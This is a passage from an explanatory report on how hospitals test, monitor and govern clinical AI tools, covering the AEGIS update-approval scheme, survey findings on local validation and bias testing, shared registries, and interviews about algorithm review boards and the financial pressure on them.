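Average ratings can also hide serious errors. Suppose a tool wrote 10,000 discharge notes and 10 of them left out a vital medicine. Those 10 would be too few to noticeably lower the average score clinicians gave the tool.

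Monitoring should lead to a decision when results get worse. *AEGIS*, a proposed scheme for medical AI that changes over time, has four possible outcomes: approval, conditional approval, clinical review and rejection. All four occurred in a test on sepsis prediction. The scheme compares each new version with a minimum safety level and a fixed earlier result. The fixed comparison matters because a model could lose one percentage point of accuracy with each update, and so ten points after ten updates, without ever looking much worse than the version before it.

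Withdrawing a tool can be dangerous if staff have come to depend on it. Suppose nurses stopped checking patients for sepsis by hand when a model took over. If the hospital suddenly switched the model off, nobody would be checking. Joyce and colleagues recommend that, before deployment, teams plan a substitute way of working and set the safety limits that would lead them to pause the tool.

### Whether hospitals test and monitor in practice

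Many hospitals use predictive models without testing them properly on their own patients. In Health Affairs in January 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals and found that about 65% used AI or predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals that belonged to a larger system, had higher operating margins or developed their own models were more likely to test locally.

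The survey relies on hospitals' own reports, and a "test" could be anything from a long silent trial to a quick look at old records. The pattern is still worrying because a small independent hospital may differ most from the places where a vendor tested its model and also be least able to check whether the model works there.

Monitoring after approval also seems underdeveloped. Joyce and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with health systems, developers and regulators, found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when clinical AI is in use. They describe Bryan Health, a Nebraska health system where five groups each review a proposed tool using a 12-question assessment. In March 2026, Bryan was still working out its criteria for monitoring tools after deployment.

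Smaller hospitals could share some of this work. The American College of Radiology collects results from certain AI tools at participating organisations and reports back to each one. It can spot a decline in a tool's performance sooner than a single hospital with only a few cases. A shared registry can't fully replace local testing, but a hospital without data scientists could use it to see that a tool was doing worse there than elsewhere.

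### Leadership support and financial pressure

*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 people who work with AI or data science, held between July and September 2023. Eight of them described a review board at their organisation. Four of these boards were in health, two were in finance, and the others were in government and technology. Three of the health boards and both finance boards could decide whether an algorithm went ahead. The other three boards could not.

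The boards with this power made decisions in different ways. One health board needed a unanimous vote, another needed a majority, and the third left the decision to its co-chairs. A unanimity rule lets one doubtful member block a system, whether it is risky or good. Approval times also varied, with a finance participant saying low-risk approvals could be almost instant and a health participant saying full approval could take more than a year for a system working within medical records.

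Six participants said leadership support was important to success, and three of them thought it mattered most. They said committed executives brought staff, money and attention. The most common factor, named by ten people, was fitting AI review into the organisation's existing controls. Duke did this by adding an AI flag to its incident reports instead of creating a separate system.

Thirteen participants raised financial pressure, the most common difficulty. Seven said colleagues saw AI governance as losing the organisation money by slowing development. Three worried that governance jobs would be vulnerable in an economic downturn. Two, from finance and healthcare, said their organisations would not compromise on governance even when it was expensive, partly because a failure could damage their reputation.

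With only 17 interviews, these counts can't show how common each problem is. Hadley and colleagues interviewed technical staff instead of executives, so the study is better evidence of how pressure feels to the people doing the work than of why leaders apply it. But the participants worked in several sectors, and notably, many of them raised money as a problem.

Boards also found it hard to show that they were worth the cost. Some counted reviews or registered tools, but nobody could say what number would mean success. One health board counted the problems it caught before deployment, which is a better measure. A board can defend its budget more easily by showing that it caught a sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases than by reporting how many reviews it completed.
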